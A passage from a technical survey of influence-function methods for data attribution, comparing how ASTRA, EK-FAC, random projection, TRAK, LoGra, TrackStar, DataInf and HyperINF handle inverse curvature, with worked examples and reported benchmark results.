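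ASTRA improved the LDS in almost every setting. The LDS values mentioned earlier, about 0.5 for a single model and 0.6 for scores averaged over several, came from ASTRA. The largest improvement was on ResNet-9, where ASTRA raised the LDS of the averaged scores from EK-FAC's 0.25 to 0.6. Wang and colleagues attribute this large gain to EK-FAC's two extra assumptions about convolutional layers, which are that derivatives at different image positions are uncorrelated and that they have the same statistics.

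Averaging over models generally helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. Averaging reduces errors that vary between training runs, but not errors that EK-FAC makes consistently. On clothing images, a better IHVP made much more difference with averaging than without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that randomness in training was the main limit on accuracy there.

Wang and colleagues also used ASTRA inside SOURCE, which divided training into three segments and needed an IHVP for each. Computing these products more accurately improved the LDS in most settings. SOURCE also needs matrix exponentials to carry an effect from one segment through the later ones, but they found no evidence that approximating those more accurately would help.

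These results are a reason to compute the IHVP more accurately for attribution than is usually worthwhile in training. An optimizer takes many noisy steps, so extra computation often helps more when used for another step than for improving the current one. An influence calculation, by contrast, uses the IHVP directly in every score.

### Convergence and cost

In four of the settings, Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with plain LiSSA step by step, without momentum. They tried step sizes from 1 to 0.00001 in powers of ten and chose the one that gave the lowest value of the solver's own objective. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while LiSSA was still improving slowly.

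| Data | Best step size for LiSSA | Best step size for ASTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1 | 0.01 |
| Clothing images | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Concrete | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A user without retrained models cannot measure how strongly LiSSA's LDS depends on the step size, so a step size that works across datasets is a practical advantage. The best step size for ASTRA is far below the value of 1 that worked in the three-direction example. Either EK-FAC badly underestimates the curvature in some directions of these networks, or minibatch noise requires smaller steps.

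The main experiments used smaller steps, with momentum that multiplied their effect about tenfold. On ResNet-9, the step size began at 0.00014 and halved every 50 steps. Over 200 steps, these settings would remove only about 12% of an error in a direction where the preconditioned curvature is 1, but more than 90% where it is 20 or higher. If the reported settings are right, most of the improvement on ResNet-9 came from directions where EK-FAC had greatly underestimated the curvature and so made the IHVP far too large.

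The extra computation depends on the size of the dataset. For GPT-2, ASTRA took 300 steps with 16 sequences each, so it processed 4,800 sequences per query, about one pass over the training set. On handwritten digits, it took 200 steps with 256 images each, which is more than eight passes. Wang and colleagues describe the computation for the iterations as relatively small compared with the total for EK-FAC influence, but on the digits the iterations take more computation than fitting EK-FAC and scoring every training image.

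The compute per step depends on the batch size, not the size of the training set, so for a large corpus the iterations would add little to the compute needed for the training gradients.

### The disagreement over low-curvature directions

Preconditioning mainly speeds up convergence in flat directions, so its success suggests that these directions matter for influence. Schioppa and colleagues had argued that they matter little. Their lemmas show that an error of fixed size in a flat direction barely raises the quadratic being minimised, and that noise in the curvature estimate does the most damage there. They also cite earlier work in which gradient updates lined up with the leading eigenvectors. In their experiments, the truncated inverse was also better than the exact one at finding mislabelled digits.

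Wang and colleagues tested the importance of flat directions on the MLPs for handwritten digits and clothing images:

1. They set the damping to 0.0001, about a fiftieth of its value in the main experiments, so that it would not hide the effect of small eigenvalues.
2. They formed five nested subspaces from EK-FAC's eigenvectors. The smallest contained those with eigenvalues above 0.1, and the largest those with eigenvalues above 0.00001.
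3. They ran LiSSA and ASTRA on a query, projected the current estimate of the IHVP onto each subspace as the solver progressed, and computed the LDS of the resulting scores.

Keeping only the high-curvature directions clearly lowered the LDS. LiSSA converged first in those directions, but the LDS continued to rise substantially as the low-curvature directions converged. With ASTRA, the low-curvature directions converged much sooner.

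The experiment covers only one query on each of two small networks, and EK-FAC's eigenvectors only approximate the true ones. The subspaces also differ in size, so the result shows that the flat directions matter together but doesn't show that each one matters as much as a steep one. The effect would probably be smaller with the damping used in the main experiments.

### Different errors and different tests

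The first lemma measures error in the quadratic, while the LDS depends on the scores, so the lemma is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result. In the three-direction example, an error of 1 in the steepest component of the IHVP raises the quadratic by about 50, and the same error in the flattest component raises it by only 0.055. Either error changes the score by 1, because the training gradient has a component of 1 in both directions. The quadratic can therefore look nearly converged once the steep directions settle, even if the scores are still changing.

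The lemma about noise is also correct, but the error from noise must be compared with the error from discarding a direction. Discarding a direction sets its contribution to zero, a relative error of 100%. If the eigenvector is correct, keeping the direction gives a smaller error unless the estimated damped curvature is less than half the true damped curvature. Damping prevents this wherever the true undamped curvature is below λ and the undamped estimate is not negative.

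With damping, the flattest direction in the three-direction example contributes 9.09. If a noisy estimate put its curvature at 0 instead of 0.01, the contribution would be 10, and if the estimate were 0.05, it would be 6.67. Discarding the direction would make the contribution zero, which is much further from 9.09 than either estimate. Without damping, estimating the curvature as 0.001 would change the contribution from 100 to 1,000, and discarding the direction would be the smaller mistake. Schioppa and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for an undamped inverse.

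The two groups also used different tests. Finding mislabelled images requires only that unusual examples have high self-influence, and an unusually large gradient is often enough for that. Schioppa and colleagues trained their larger digit classifier for 100 epochs with regularisation and repeated the search for mislabelled images. Gradient dot products at the final checkpoint, which ignore curvature, had an average precision of 97.9, compared with 87.3 for LiSSA and 80.2 for Arnoldi iteration with 100 eigenvectors. This test therefore reveals little about which curvature directions matter. The LDS is a more demanding test because it checks the scores against retraining.

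Hong and colleagues describe the general possibility that influence functions are very sensitive to some curvature errors and much less sensitive to others. In flat directions, a rough estimate of the curvature seems to harm the damped calculation much less than leaving the direction out.

In the extreme case, some directions are exactly flat, and the Hessian has no inverse without damping. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, by Kreer, Wu and colleagues, avoids inverting the Hessian by averaging over a probability distribution of parameters instead of using a single trained set.

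### Common directions and common words

Klochkov and Liu offer an explanation of what flat directions might contain. Multiplying every influence score by λ does not change the ranking, and the inverse then multiplies a gradient's component along each eigenvector by

λ / (σ + λ).

This is close to 0 if σ is much larger than λ, and close to 1 if σ is much smaller. Since G equals the Fisher matrix, σ is also the mean squared component, along that eigenvector, of gradients computed with labels sampled from the model. The inverse therefore suppresses directions in which gradients are usually large and keeps those in which they are usually small. Principal component analysis instead keeps the directions with the most variation.

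Klochkov and Liu compare this to TF-IDF, a standard way to weight words in text search. Term frequency (TF) is the fraction of a document's words that match a given word. Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives more weight to words that appear in few documents, so two documents that share the word "Leonardo" count as more similar than two that share "the".

For one very simple language model, the comparison is almost an identity. A bag-of-words model ignores word order and gives each word t a fixed probability pₜ, which it computes from one parameter per word with a softmax. Suppose every document has m words, and let TF(t,d) be the frequency of t in document d:

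1. The gradient of the log-probability of d has the entry m(TF(t,d) − pₜ) for word t. It measures how much more often the word appears than the model expects.
2. The Hessian is m(diag(p) − ppᵀ), where p is the vector of word probabilities.
3. As the damping approaches zero, the influence of document d₂ on the log-probability of document d₁ approaches m Σₜ (TF(t,d₁) − pₜ)(TF(t,d₂) − pₜ)/pₜ.
4. Because word frequencies and probabilities each sum to 1, this equals m[Σₜ TF(t,d₁)TF(t,d₂)/pₜ − 1].

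For rare words, the fraction of documents containing t is about m·pₜ, so dividing by pₜ acts as an inverse document frequency weight. The usual TF-IDF formula takes the logarithm of the inverse document frequency, so it favours rare words less strongly.

Suppose two 20-word documents each contain "the" twice and "Leonardo" once, and the model's probabilities for these words are 0.05 and 0.00001. In both documents, each word's frequency exceeds its probability by about 0.05, so each word adds about 0.0025 to a plain dot product of the frequency differences. Dividing each term by the word's probability pₜ changes these contributions to 0.05 for "the" and about 250 for "Leonardo", which is 5,000 times as much. Adding damping of 0.001 to each probability reduces that ratio to about 50, which limits how far a single rare word can dominate the score.

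Eigenvectors don't correspond directly to words in a neural language model, but Klochkov and Liu looked for a similar effect in their paraphrase experiment on OPT. Claude 3 Opus wrote the ten factual sentences and their paraphrases. One pair described the Mona Lisa as a famous early 16th-century painting by Leonardo da Vinci.

Gradient similarity was the cosine between the gradients of two sentences' next-word losses. Influence similarity was the influence between the two sentences, computed with the damped inverse and divided by the square root of the product of their self-influences, so that each sentence had a similarity of 1 with itself. LiSSA computed the inverse in 1,000 steps, using batches of four 512-token sequences.

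Paraphrases have higher influence similarity than unrelated sentences. This fits the comparison with TF-IDF, but it does not establish Klochkov and Liu's suggestion that flat directions carry specific content. The paraphrases repeat most of the names, dates and numbers in the originals, so a search based only on rare words would probably match them too. Paraphrases that share no distinctive words with the originals would better test whether influence similarity reflects meaning.

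## Inverting curvature after compressing the gradients

EK-FAC and ASTRA make the inverse practical to compute but leave every gradient at full size, which makes the gradients for a whole training set too large to store. Projection methods first compress each gradient to k numbers, with k usually in the thousands, then build a k × k curvature matrix and invert it exactly.

Let Φ be a k × p matrix, so that a gradient g shrinks to Φg. The score becomes

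−(Φ∇f)ᵀ(ΦCΦᵀ + λI)⁻¹(Φ∇L).

The program computes ΦCΦᵀ without forming C, by averaging the outer product of each compressed gradient with itself, and it saves the compressed gradients in the same pass over the data. Each query then requires one new gradient, one multiplication by a k × k matrix and one k-dimensional dot product per training example. Most programs compute the gradients using the training labels, so C is the empirical Fisher matrix and has the distortions described earlier.

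### What random projection guarantees

The usual choice for Φ is a matrix of random numbers with mean zero and variance 1/k. The dot product of two compressed gradients then equals the original dot product on average, with a typical error of about 1/√k times the product of the two gradients' lengths. With k = 10,000, the error is about 1% of that product, however many parameters the model has. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that to preserve all the distances between n vectors to within a fraction ε, k only has to grow in proportion to log(n)/ε².

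Park and colleagues use this lemma to justify the projection in TRAK. In *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that an influence score is not a dot product. Compression also changes the matrix to be inverted, which the lemma does not cover.

Suppose a curvature matrix has two million directions, half with eigenvalue 1 and half with 0.01, and the damping is 0.1. The exact inverse divides gradients by 1.1 in the first half and by 0.11 in the second, a tenfold difference. Compressing to k = 10,000 directions spreads the total curvature of 1.01 million across them, so each gets about 101, and all the eigenvalues of ΦCΦᵀ lie between roughly 80 and 120. The compressed inverse therefore divides everything by about 100, which removes the tenfold difference. The projection preserves dot products to within about 1%, but the final score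 is little more than a dot product because the inverse no longer treats the two halves differently.

Hu and colleagues prove that, without damping, compression preserves every score between gradients in the range of C (the directions with nonzero curvature) only if Φ maps different vectors in that range to different points. Preservation is then exact, but k must be at least the rank of C. For a large network, the rank is typically close to the number of training examples, so a million examples would need k of about a million, and the k × k matrix would take up 4 terabytes.

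### Effective dimension

Damping lowers this requirement. Hu and colleagues show that k then depends on the effective dimension of C, defined as

d(λ) = Σₖ σₖ/(σₖ + λ).

A direction adds almost 1 to the sum if its eigenvalue is far above λ, and almost 0 if it is far below. In the three-direction example, with eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 and damping of 0.1, the terms are 0.999, 0.909 and 0.091, for a total of 2.00. Damping of 10 would lower the total to 1.00, and damping of 0.001 would raise it to 2.91. In the example with two million directions, the sum is exactly one million, so k = 10,000 was far too small.

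The proof shows why flat directions count for so little:

1. When C is the empirical Fisher matrix, every training gradient has the form C^½y for some vector y. The damped influence between two such gradients has magnitude yᵀC(C + λI)⁻¹y′.
2. Compression replaces C in this expression with Ĉ = C^½ΦᵀΦC^½ and changes nothing else.
3. Since C(C + λI)⁻¹ = I − λ(C + λI)⁻¹, and likewise for Ĉ, the two scores agree if Ĉ + λI is close to C + λI.
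4. In directions where σ is far below λ, both matrices are close to λ. Even a large relative error in the curvature there has little effect.

It follows that a k of order [d(λ) + log(1/δ)]/ε² is enough, with probability 1 − δ, to keep the error for all gradients in the range of C below

ε·√(gᵀC⁻¹g)·√(g′ᵀC⁻¹g′).

Hu and colleagues also construct matrices for which a Gaussian projection with a much smaller k fails, so the dependence on d(λ) is unavoidable in the worst case.

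The bound is weaker than it looks because it measures the error relative to undamped self-influences. In the three-direction example, both self-influences are 101.01, so ε = 0.1 allows an error of 10.1 in a damped score of 10.01. Guaranteeing 10% accuracy would require an ε of about 0.01 and a k 100 times larger.

The bound also doesn't cover a query whose gradient lies partly outside the range of C. Suppose the only training gradient is (1,0) and the query gradient is (0,1), so the true influence is zero. If Φ adds the two entries together, both gradients become 1, and with damping of 0.1 the score is −0.91. Hu and colleagues call this leakage, and their guarantee against it again requires k to grow with the rank of C, even with damping.

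In practice the errors were smaller than the theory allows. Hu and colleagues tested three small image classifiers, each with 5,000 training examples, and the error began to fall once k reached about d(λ). But the damping that minimized compression error did not give the highest LDS, since strong damping makes the scores easier to compress partly by removing the effect of curvature. They recommend choosing the λ with the highest LDS at a large k, then setting k to 10 to 100 times d(λ).

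Because σ/(σ + λ) is at most σ/λ, the effective dimension cannot exceed the trace of C divided by λ. For the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, Klochkov and Liu's estimate of the trace gives an upper bound of about 2,400 at their damping of 5 and 242,000 at a damping of 0.05. A few thousand numbers per gradient may therefore be enough at a damping of 5 but far too few at 0.05.

### TRAK and dense projection

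TRAK treats a trained classifier as a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. Its output function is f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. The program computes the gradient of f for every training example, compresses it with a dense random matrix, and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix Z. With φ(z) for the compressed gradient of a query and φᵢ for that of training example i, the score is

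φ(z)ᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹φᵢ·(1 − pᵢ).

ZᵀZ is a compressed Gauss-Newton matrix without the per-example weights. The full Gauss-Newton matrix weights each example by p(1 − p), and the empirical Fisher by (1 − p)², but TRAK weights all examples equally. Park and colleagues dropped the p(1 − p) weights because including them lowered the LDS from 0.499 to 0.403 in a test on photographs of cats and dogs. TRAK then averages over several models trained on random halves of the data and, on some tasks, sets small scores to zero.

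The same test gives strong evidence that curvature still matters after compression. With k = 2,000, removing the inverse matrix cut the LDS from 0.499 to 0.056.

The table lists the settings and results for four tasks. In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Storage is calculated at four bytes per number and includes all the models.

| Task | Numbers per gradient | Models | Storage per example | LDS, TRAK | LDS, LiSSA |
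|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 4,000 | 5 | 80 kilobytes | 0.20 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 20 | 1.6 megabytes | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| QNLI | 4,000 | 10 | 160 kilobytes | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet | 15,000 | 100 | 6 megabytes | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The comparison favours TRAK, because Park and colleagues ran LiSSA on the last layer only, and on a single model for CIFAR-10 and QNLI.

On the cats and dogs data, the LDS rose with k, peaked and then fell. The peak came at a larger k when TRAK averaged over more models. Park and colleagues suspect that a small k acts as regularisation. This fits the two-million-direction example, where compression evened out the eigenvalues much as damping would. TRAK has no damping, and ZᵀZ has no inverse once k exceeds the number of training examples.

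Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that projection shrinks an example's score on itself in proportion to k/p, but shrinks its score on an unrelated query only in proportion to √(k/p). If k is too small, related and unrelated examples become impossible to tell apart. In a simulation with 200 parameters, the ratio of the 5th percentile of related scores to the 95th percentile of unrelated scores fell from 1.49 before projection to 1.11 with k = 100 and 0.42 with k = 20.

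This would rule out compressing billions of parameters to thousands of numbers if it applied to every model, but Tong and colleagues prove their main results for models with fewer parameters than training examples and with well-conditioned Hessians. In such models every direction matters, and without damping the effective dimension equals p. Networks with a few steep directions and many flat ones should tolerate much more compression, provided the damping is high enough.

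The other obstacle is storing and applying the projection matrix Φ. For 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, Φ would take up more than a terabyte. Park and colleagues wrote GPU code that generates its entries as needed instead of storing them, but projecting each gradient still takes kp multiplications. Schioppa found that the running time of this code grew with k, while that of the structured sketches described earlier stayed constant.

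### LoGra: compressing before multiplying

LoGra avoids both the huge projection matrix and the full gradient. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, start from the same outer-product form as K-FAC. For a sequence of tokens, this makes a layer's gradient Σₜ aₜ ⊗ sₜ, with a for activations and s for output gradients. They choose a projection with the same structure, Φ = Φ_A ⊗ Φ_S. The rule for multiplying Kronecker products then gives

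(Φ_A ⊗ Φ_S) Σₜ (aₜ ⊗ sₜ) = Σₜ (Φ_A aₜ) ⊗ (Φ_S sₜ).

The program can therefore compress the activations and the output gradients separately and multiply only the short vectors. Take a = (1,2) and s = (3,−1), with Φ_A = (1,1) and Φ_S = (1,2). Then a compresses to 3 and s to 1, and their product is 3. Forming the full gradient, with rows (3,6) and (−1,−2), and then compressing it on both sides also gives 3.

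For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, compressing each side to 64 numbers gives k = 4,096. The two small matrices take 5 megabytes, whereas a dense Φ would take 1.1 terabytes. For a 512-token sequence, computing the compressed gradient this way takes about 50 times less arithmetic than forming the full gradient. Choe and colleagues implement the compression by adding a small side branch to each layer, with Φ_A at its entrance, a matrix of zeros in the middle and Φ_S at its exit. The zeros leave the model's output unchanged, and ordinary backpropagation to the middle matrix gives the compressed gradient.

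LoGra keeps a separate k × k curvature matrix for each layer. Like K-FAC, it ignores interactions between layers, but within a layer it does not assume activations and output gradients are independent.

Choe and colleagues ran it on the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 and a billion tokens of web text. The figures are for one A100 GPU.

| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second in the initial pass | 1,740, then 419 | 4,696 |
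| Disk storage | 89 gigabytes | 3.5 terabytes |
| Pairs scored per second, 4 queries at a time | 12.2 | 1,600 |
| Pairs scored per second, 256 queries at a time | – | 79,004 |
| GPU memory while scoring | 75 gigabytes | 14 to 15 gigabytes |

They report a 6,500-fold speedup by comparing LoGra's last scoring speed with EK-FAC's. When both methods process 4 queries at a time, the speedup is about 130-fold. Most of the benefit comes from not recomputing gradients. They estimate that scoring 256 queries with EK-FAC would take 11,300 GPU hours, which implies about two million training sequences. At the speeds in the table, LoGra would need about 59 hours for the initial pass and less than two hours for scoring. It stores about 1.8 megabytes per sequence, compared with 16 gigabytes for a full gradient in 16-bit precision.

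The evidence on accuracy comes from smaller models. Choe and colleagues measured the LDS on clothing images, CIFAR-10 and GPT-2, with k = 16,384 per layer. LoGra scored slightly below EK-FAC and clearly above gradient dot products. It also beat TRAK on the two image tasks. Replacing the random matrices with the leading eigenvectors of K-FAC's factors raised the score on the image tasks but not on GPT-2.

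On the billion-token corpus, the only available check was whether the top-ranked text looked relevant. It often did for Llama 3, but less often for Pythia-1.4B, a weaker model. For an answer about American healthcare, Pythia's top-ranked text was a passage on a car designer's career and heart transplant.

Hu and colleagues find that a factored projection needs a larger k than a dense one for the same guarantee, because each side must be accurate on its own. Halving the permitted error multiplies the required k by 16, compared with 4 for a dense projection. Their proof covers only curvature that is a single Kronecker product, which LoGra's is not. The choice of k also affects LoGra's damping. Choe and colleagues set the damping to 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue of the curvature matrix, and a random projection spreads roughly the same total curvature over k eigenvalues. Quadrupling k therefore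 cuts the damping to about a quarter, so runs with different k estimate somewhat different quantities.

### TrackStar's second moments and normalization

TrackStar, a method for tracing a language model's output to its pretraining text, also compresses the two sides of each layer separately. Its curvature matrix, as Sindlinger and colleagues describe it, is the average outer product, or second moment, of the compressed gradients of both the training examples and the queries. Directions that are common among the queries, perhaps because the queries share a template, therefore count as high-curvature, and the inverse suppresses them. A query's scores therefore depend on which other queries the user included.

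TrackStar then scales each corrected gradient to length 1, so the score becomes a cosine. This prevents examples with unusually large gradients from ranking highly for every query. Choe and colleagues ran into the same problem with LoGra and divided each score by a measure of the training example's self-influence. However, the normalized score no longer estimates the effect of removing a training example, because tripling the example's gradient triples that predicted effect but leaves the cosine unchanged.

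Sindlinger and colleagues report that TrackStar was worse than BM25, a standard keyword search, at finding training text that states a given fact. Finding such text is only a rough test of influence, as is Bao and colleagues' search for fact-stating sentences.

### Sparse projection and dropout

If most entries of Φ are zero, compression takes far less arithmetic. With s nonzero entries in each column, compressing a gradient takes about sp multiplications instead of kp. Hu and colleagues used such a sparse projection in their experiments, and their theory covers it.

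Zhang and Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, go further and keep only k randomly chosen entries of each gradient, using the same positions for every example. They call this dropout, after the training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. This compression needs no projection matrix or multiplications. Inverting the curvature of those entries gives the influence score for a model in which only those k parameters can change.

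Dropout can discard the important entries of a gradient. Suppose a gradient has a million entries, of which only 1,000 are nonzero. Keeping 1,000 entries at random retains one nonzero entry on average, and 37% of the time it retains none. A dense projection to 1,000 numbers would preserve the gradient's length to within a few percent. Zhang and Amiri derive a smaller upper bound on the error for dropout than for Gaussian projection, but this does not show that dropout's error is smaller.

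They tested the method on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, which they fine-tuned with low-rank adapters (pairs of thin matrices trained in place of full weight matrices). They flipped 20% of the training labels and used influence to find them. The table shows detection scores for the smallest adapters on four text-classification tasks.

| Method | MRPC | QNLI | QQP | SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
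| No curvature | 0.687 | 0.639 | 0.666 | 0.814 |
| Gaussian projection | 0.823 | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.933 |
| Leading components | 0.833 | 0.792 | 0.803 | 0.932 |
| Dropout | 0.825 | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.935 |
| No compression | 0.832 | 0.794 | 0.807 | 0.802 |

The three compressed methods differ by at most 0.012, often less than the variation between runs, so dropout seems to lose little here. But on SST2 all three beat the uncompressed calculation by a wide margin, so, as with Arnoldi iteration, finding mislabelled data is a poor test of how closely a method approximates the inverse.

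### Curvature or gradient similarity

TRAK, LoGra, TrackStar and dropout compression all invert a curvature matrix, whereas GradSim and compressed versions of TracIn skip this step and measure only gradient similarity. The inverse made a large difference for language models as well as for TRAK's image classifiers. On GPT-2, Li and colleagues measured a fivefold gain in LDS from adding a damped inverse to gradients compressed as in LoGra.

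Inverting the k × k matrix ΦCΦᵀ is nearly equivalent to using gradient similarity if the damping is far above the matrix's eigenvalues, or if k is so small that the eigenvalues are nearly equal. In both cases the inverse multiplies every compressed gradient by almost the same number. Users can check for this by computing the eigenvalues before scoring anything.

Increasing k is the natural remedy, but the curvature matrix grows with k². Compressing each side of a GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs to a quarter of its size gives k = 147,456, and that layer's matrix alone takes up 87 gigabytes. LoRIF avoids storing the full matrix by keeping only its leading directions.

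## Closed-form influence for low-rank adapters

Projection methods compress the gradients after training, whereas low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models, keeps them small from the start by training only a few new parameters. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives a formula for influence in such models that needs no iteration and no stored curvature matrix. *HyperINF* (Zhou, Fan and Jaggi, 2025) inverts a simplified curvature matrix more accurately.

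### How LoRA shrinks the problem

LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses

W = W₀ + cUV,

where U has r columns, V has r rows and c is a constant. The table compares a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix with an adapter of rank r = 8.

| | Full matrix | Rank-8 adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | 16.8 million | 65,536 |
| Entries in the curvature block | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
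| Memory at four bytes per entry | 1.1 petabytes | 17 gigabytes |
| Operations to invert | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

A large GPU can hold and invert one such block. Storing all the blocks for a model with 64 adapters at once would take 1.1 terabytes, but a program can process them one at a time.

The adapter's curvature matrix G still needs damping because it is singular. Doubling U and halving V leaves UV unchanged, as does replacing them with UA and A⁻¹V for any invertible matrix A. At rank 8, A has 64 entries, which gives 64 directions in which the model's outputs do not change and G has zero curvature.

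If Γ is the gradient for the full matrix W, the adapter's gradients are cΓVᵀ for U and cUᵀΓ for V. Training starts with U at zero and V random. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) shows that the first step therefore changes only U, using the full gradient multiplied by a random matrix. This is much like the random projections of the previous section. Zhou and colleagues first train for one epoch to avoid scoring data with gradients from an untrained adapter.

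### Averaging inverses instead of inverting an average

DataInf treats layers separately and takes C to be the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the layer's gradient for training example i. The gradients use the training labels, so this is the empirical Fisher matrix. The damped matrix is then an average of n simple matrices, gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI. DataInf inverts each one and averages the results:

[(1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)]⁻¹ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

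The individual inverses are easy because ggᵀ + λI has eigenvalue λ + ‖g‖² along g and λ in every perpendicular direction. The Sherman-Morrison formula, the one-vector case of the Woodbury identity, gives

(ggᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)[I − ggᵀ/(λ + ‖g‖²)].

With v for the query gradient, the layer's contribution to the influence score of training example k is

−(1/λ)[v·gₖ − (1/n) Σᵢ (v·gᵢ)(gᵢ·gₖ)/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)].

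The first term is the plain gradient dot product. The second subtracts the part of the similarity that the query and example k share with the rest of the training data. A program makes one pass over the training gradients to build the approximate IHVP, then takes the dot product of that IHVP with each gₖ.

The table gives the cost for one layer with p trainable parameters, up to a constant factor.

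| Method | Operations | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | np² + p³ | p² |
| LiSSA with a stored matrix | np² | p² |
| LiSSA with gradients only | np per full-data step | p |
| DataInf | np | p |

Kwon and colleagues list the stored-matrix version of LiSSA in their main comparison, but their experiments use the version that needs less computation. DataInf's advantage over this second version is that it needs no repeated steps.

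### How large the error can be

Suppose a layer has one parameter and two training examples with gradients 1 and 3. The average squared gradient is 5, so the exact inverse is 1/(5 + λ). DataInf instead averages 1/(1 + λ) and 1/(9 + λ).

| Damping | Exact inverse | DataInf | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.196 | 0.509 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.300 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.072 | 1.1 |

The approximation is never too small because 1/x is convex for positive x, so the average of the reciprocals of several positive numbers is at least the reciprocal of their average. The same holds for positive definite matrices, so for any vector v, vᵀMv is at least as large when M is DataInf's matrix as when M is the exact inverse. DataInf therefore never underestimates the magnitude of self-influence, but it can overestimate or underestimate the influence between two different gradients.

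Kwon and colleagues prove that if the gradient entries are bounded, the largest eigenvalue of the error grows no faster than p². They conclude that DataInf suits LoRA because adapters have few parameters. Their bound also contains a factor of 1/λ³, so λ cannot be close to zero. But the eigenvalues of both the exact inverse and DataInf's approximation lie between 0 and 1/λ, so the error can never exceed 1/λ, however many parameters there are. The theorem is correct, but it does not show that smaller layers have smaller errors.

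A better guide is the total correction that DataInf can make. Relative to the dot product, DataInf subtracts the matrix

(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²).

Each term has trace ‖gᵢ‖²/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²), which is less than 1, so the trace of their average is also less than 1. For the exact inverse, the corresponding trace is the effective dimension d(λ) from the previous section, which can be in the thousands. DataInf can therefore strongly suppress at most one steep direction per layer.

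In the three-direction example, again with damping of 0.1, suppose a third of the training gradients lie along each eigenvector. The table shows the contributions to the magnitude of the score.

| Eigenvalue | Exact | DataInf | Dot product divided by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 6.67 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 6.77 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.09 | 9.23 | 10 |
| Total | 10.01 | 22.67 | 30 |

DataInf overstates the steepest direction's contribution more than 600-fold, but perpendicular gradients are an unfavourable case for it. If 95% of every gradient's squared length lay along one shared direction and damping were small relative to those squared lengths, DataInf would reduce that direction's weight by 95%, which may be most of the correction needed for the ranking.

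Some adapters may come close to this favourable case. V mixes all the input channels into r numbers before they reach U, so one unusually large input channel can dominate the adapter's whole gradient update, as *GraLoRA* (2025) shows.

### Experiments on three models

Kwon and colleagues compared DataInf with the exact damped inverse on RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters. They put adapters on the attention layers' value matrices and fine-tuned on four text-classification tasks, with 20% of the labels flipped. On one task, MRPC, DataInf's scores with rank-1 adapters had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact ones, compared with 0.50 for gradient dot products and 0.45 for LiSSA. The correlation generally fell as the rank rose from 1 to 4, as one would expect if more parameters meant a higher effective dimension.

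DataInf found mislabelled examples about as well as the exact inverse and sometimes better.

Computing 4,500 scores on another task, QQP, took 13 seconds with DataInf, 70 with LiSSA and 11,279 with the exact method. The exact method was probably slow more because of the software than because of the mathematics. At rank 4, each of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers has 8,192 adapter parameters, so building and inverting all the blocks takes roughly 2 × 10¹³ multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in less than a minute.

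The LiSSA comparison is weak too. Kwon and colleagues ran ten steps of a version with the scale α fixed at 1, which diverges if any damped eigenvalue exceeds 2. They report that it often failed to converge, and that after they rescaled the gradients, its scores became plain dot products. Ten steps would also be far too few if the damping is small.

For larger models, they tested whether the highest-ranked training examples came from the same class as the query. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on ten types of sentence transformation and ten types of arithmetic problem, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on three drawing styles and 31 subjects. Recall is the share of same-class examples among the top n, where n is the number of training examples per class.

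| Task | Recall, dot product | Recall, DataInf |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformations | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| Arithmetic, answer only | 0.258 | 0.999 |
| Arithmetic with reasoning | 0.258 | 0.996 |
| Image styles | 0.533 | 0.687 |
| Image subjects | 0.210 | 0.315 |

The arithmetic results are striking, but a training example can share the query's class without influencing the answer. The sentence prompts also used a different chatbot name for each transformation, which made the classes easy to tell apart.

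Kwon and colleagues considered exact scores too expensive for these two models. But each Llama 2 task had only 900 training examples, and a small training set makes the exact calculation much easier. If the rows of Z are the n training gradients for a layer, the Woodbury identity gives

(ZᵀZ/n + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)[I − Zᵀ(nλI + ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z].

The only matrix to invert is n × n, here 900 × 900 for each layer. DataInf amounts to replacing nλI + ZZᵀ with a diagonal matrix whose entries are n(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²), which discards the dot products between the gradients of different training examples. There is little reason to accept that error with a few thousand examples or fewer.

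### HyperINF's one-sided curvature matrix

Zhou and colleagues reduce the size of the matrix instead of approximating its inverse. They write the gradient of each thin matrix as a d × r array g, where d is the layer's width. If the r columns are independent, have mean zero and follow the same distribution, then

E[vec(g)vec(g)ᵀ] = I ⊗ E[ggᵀ]/r,

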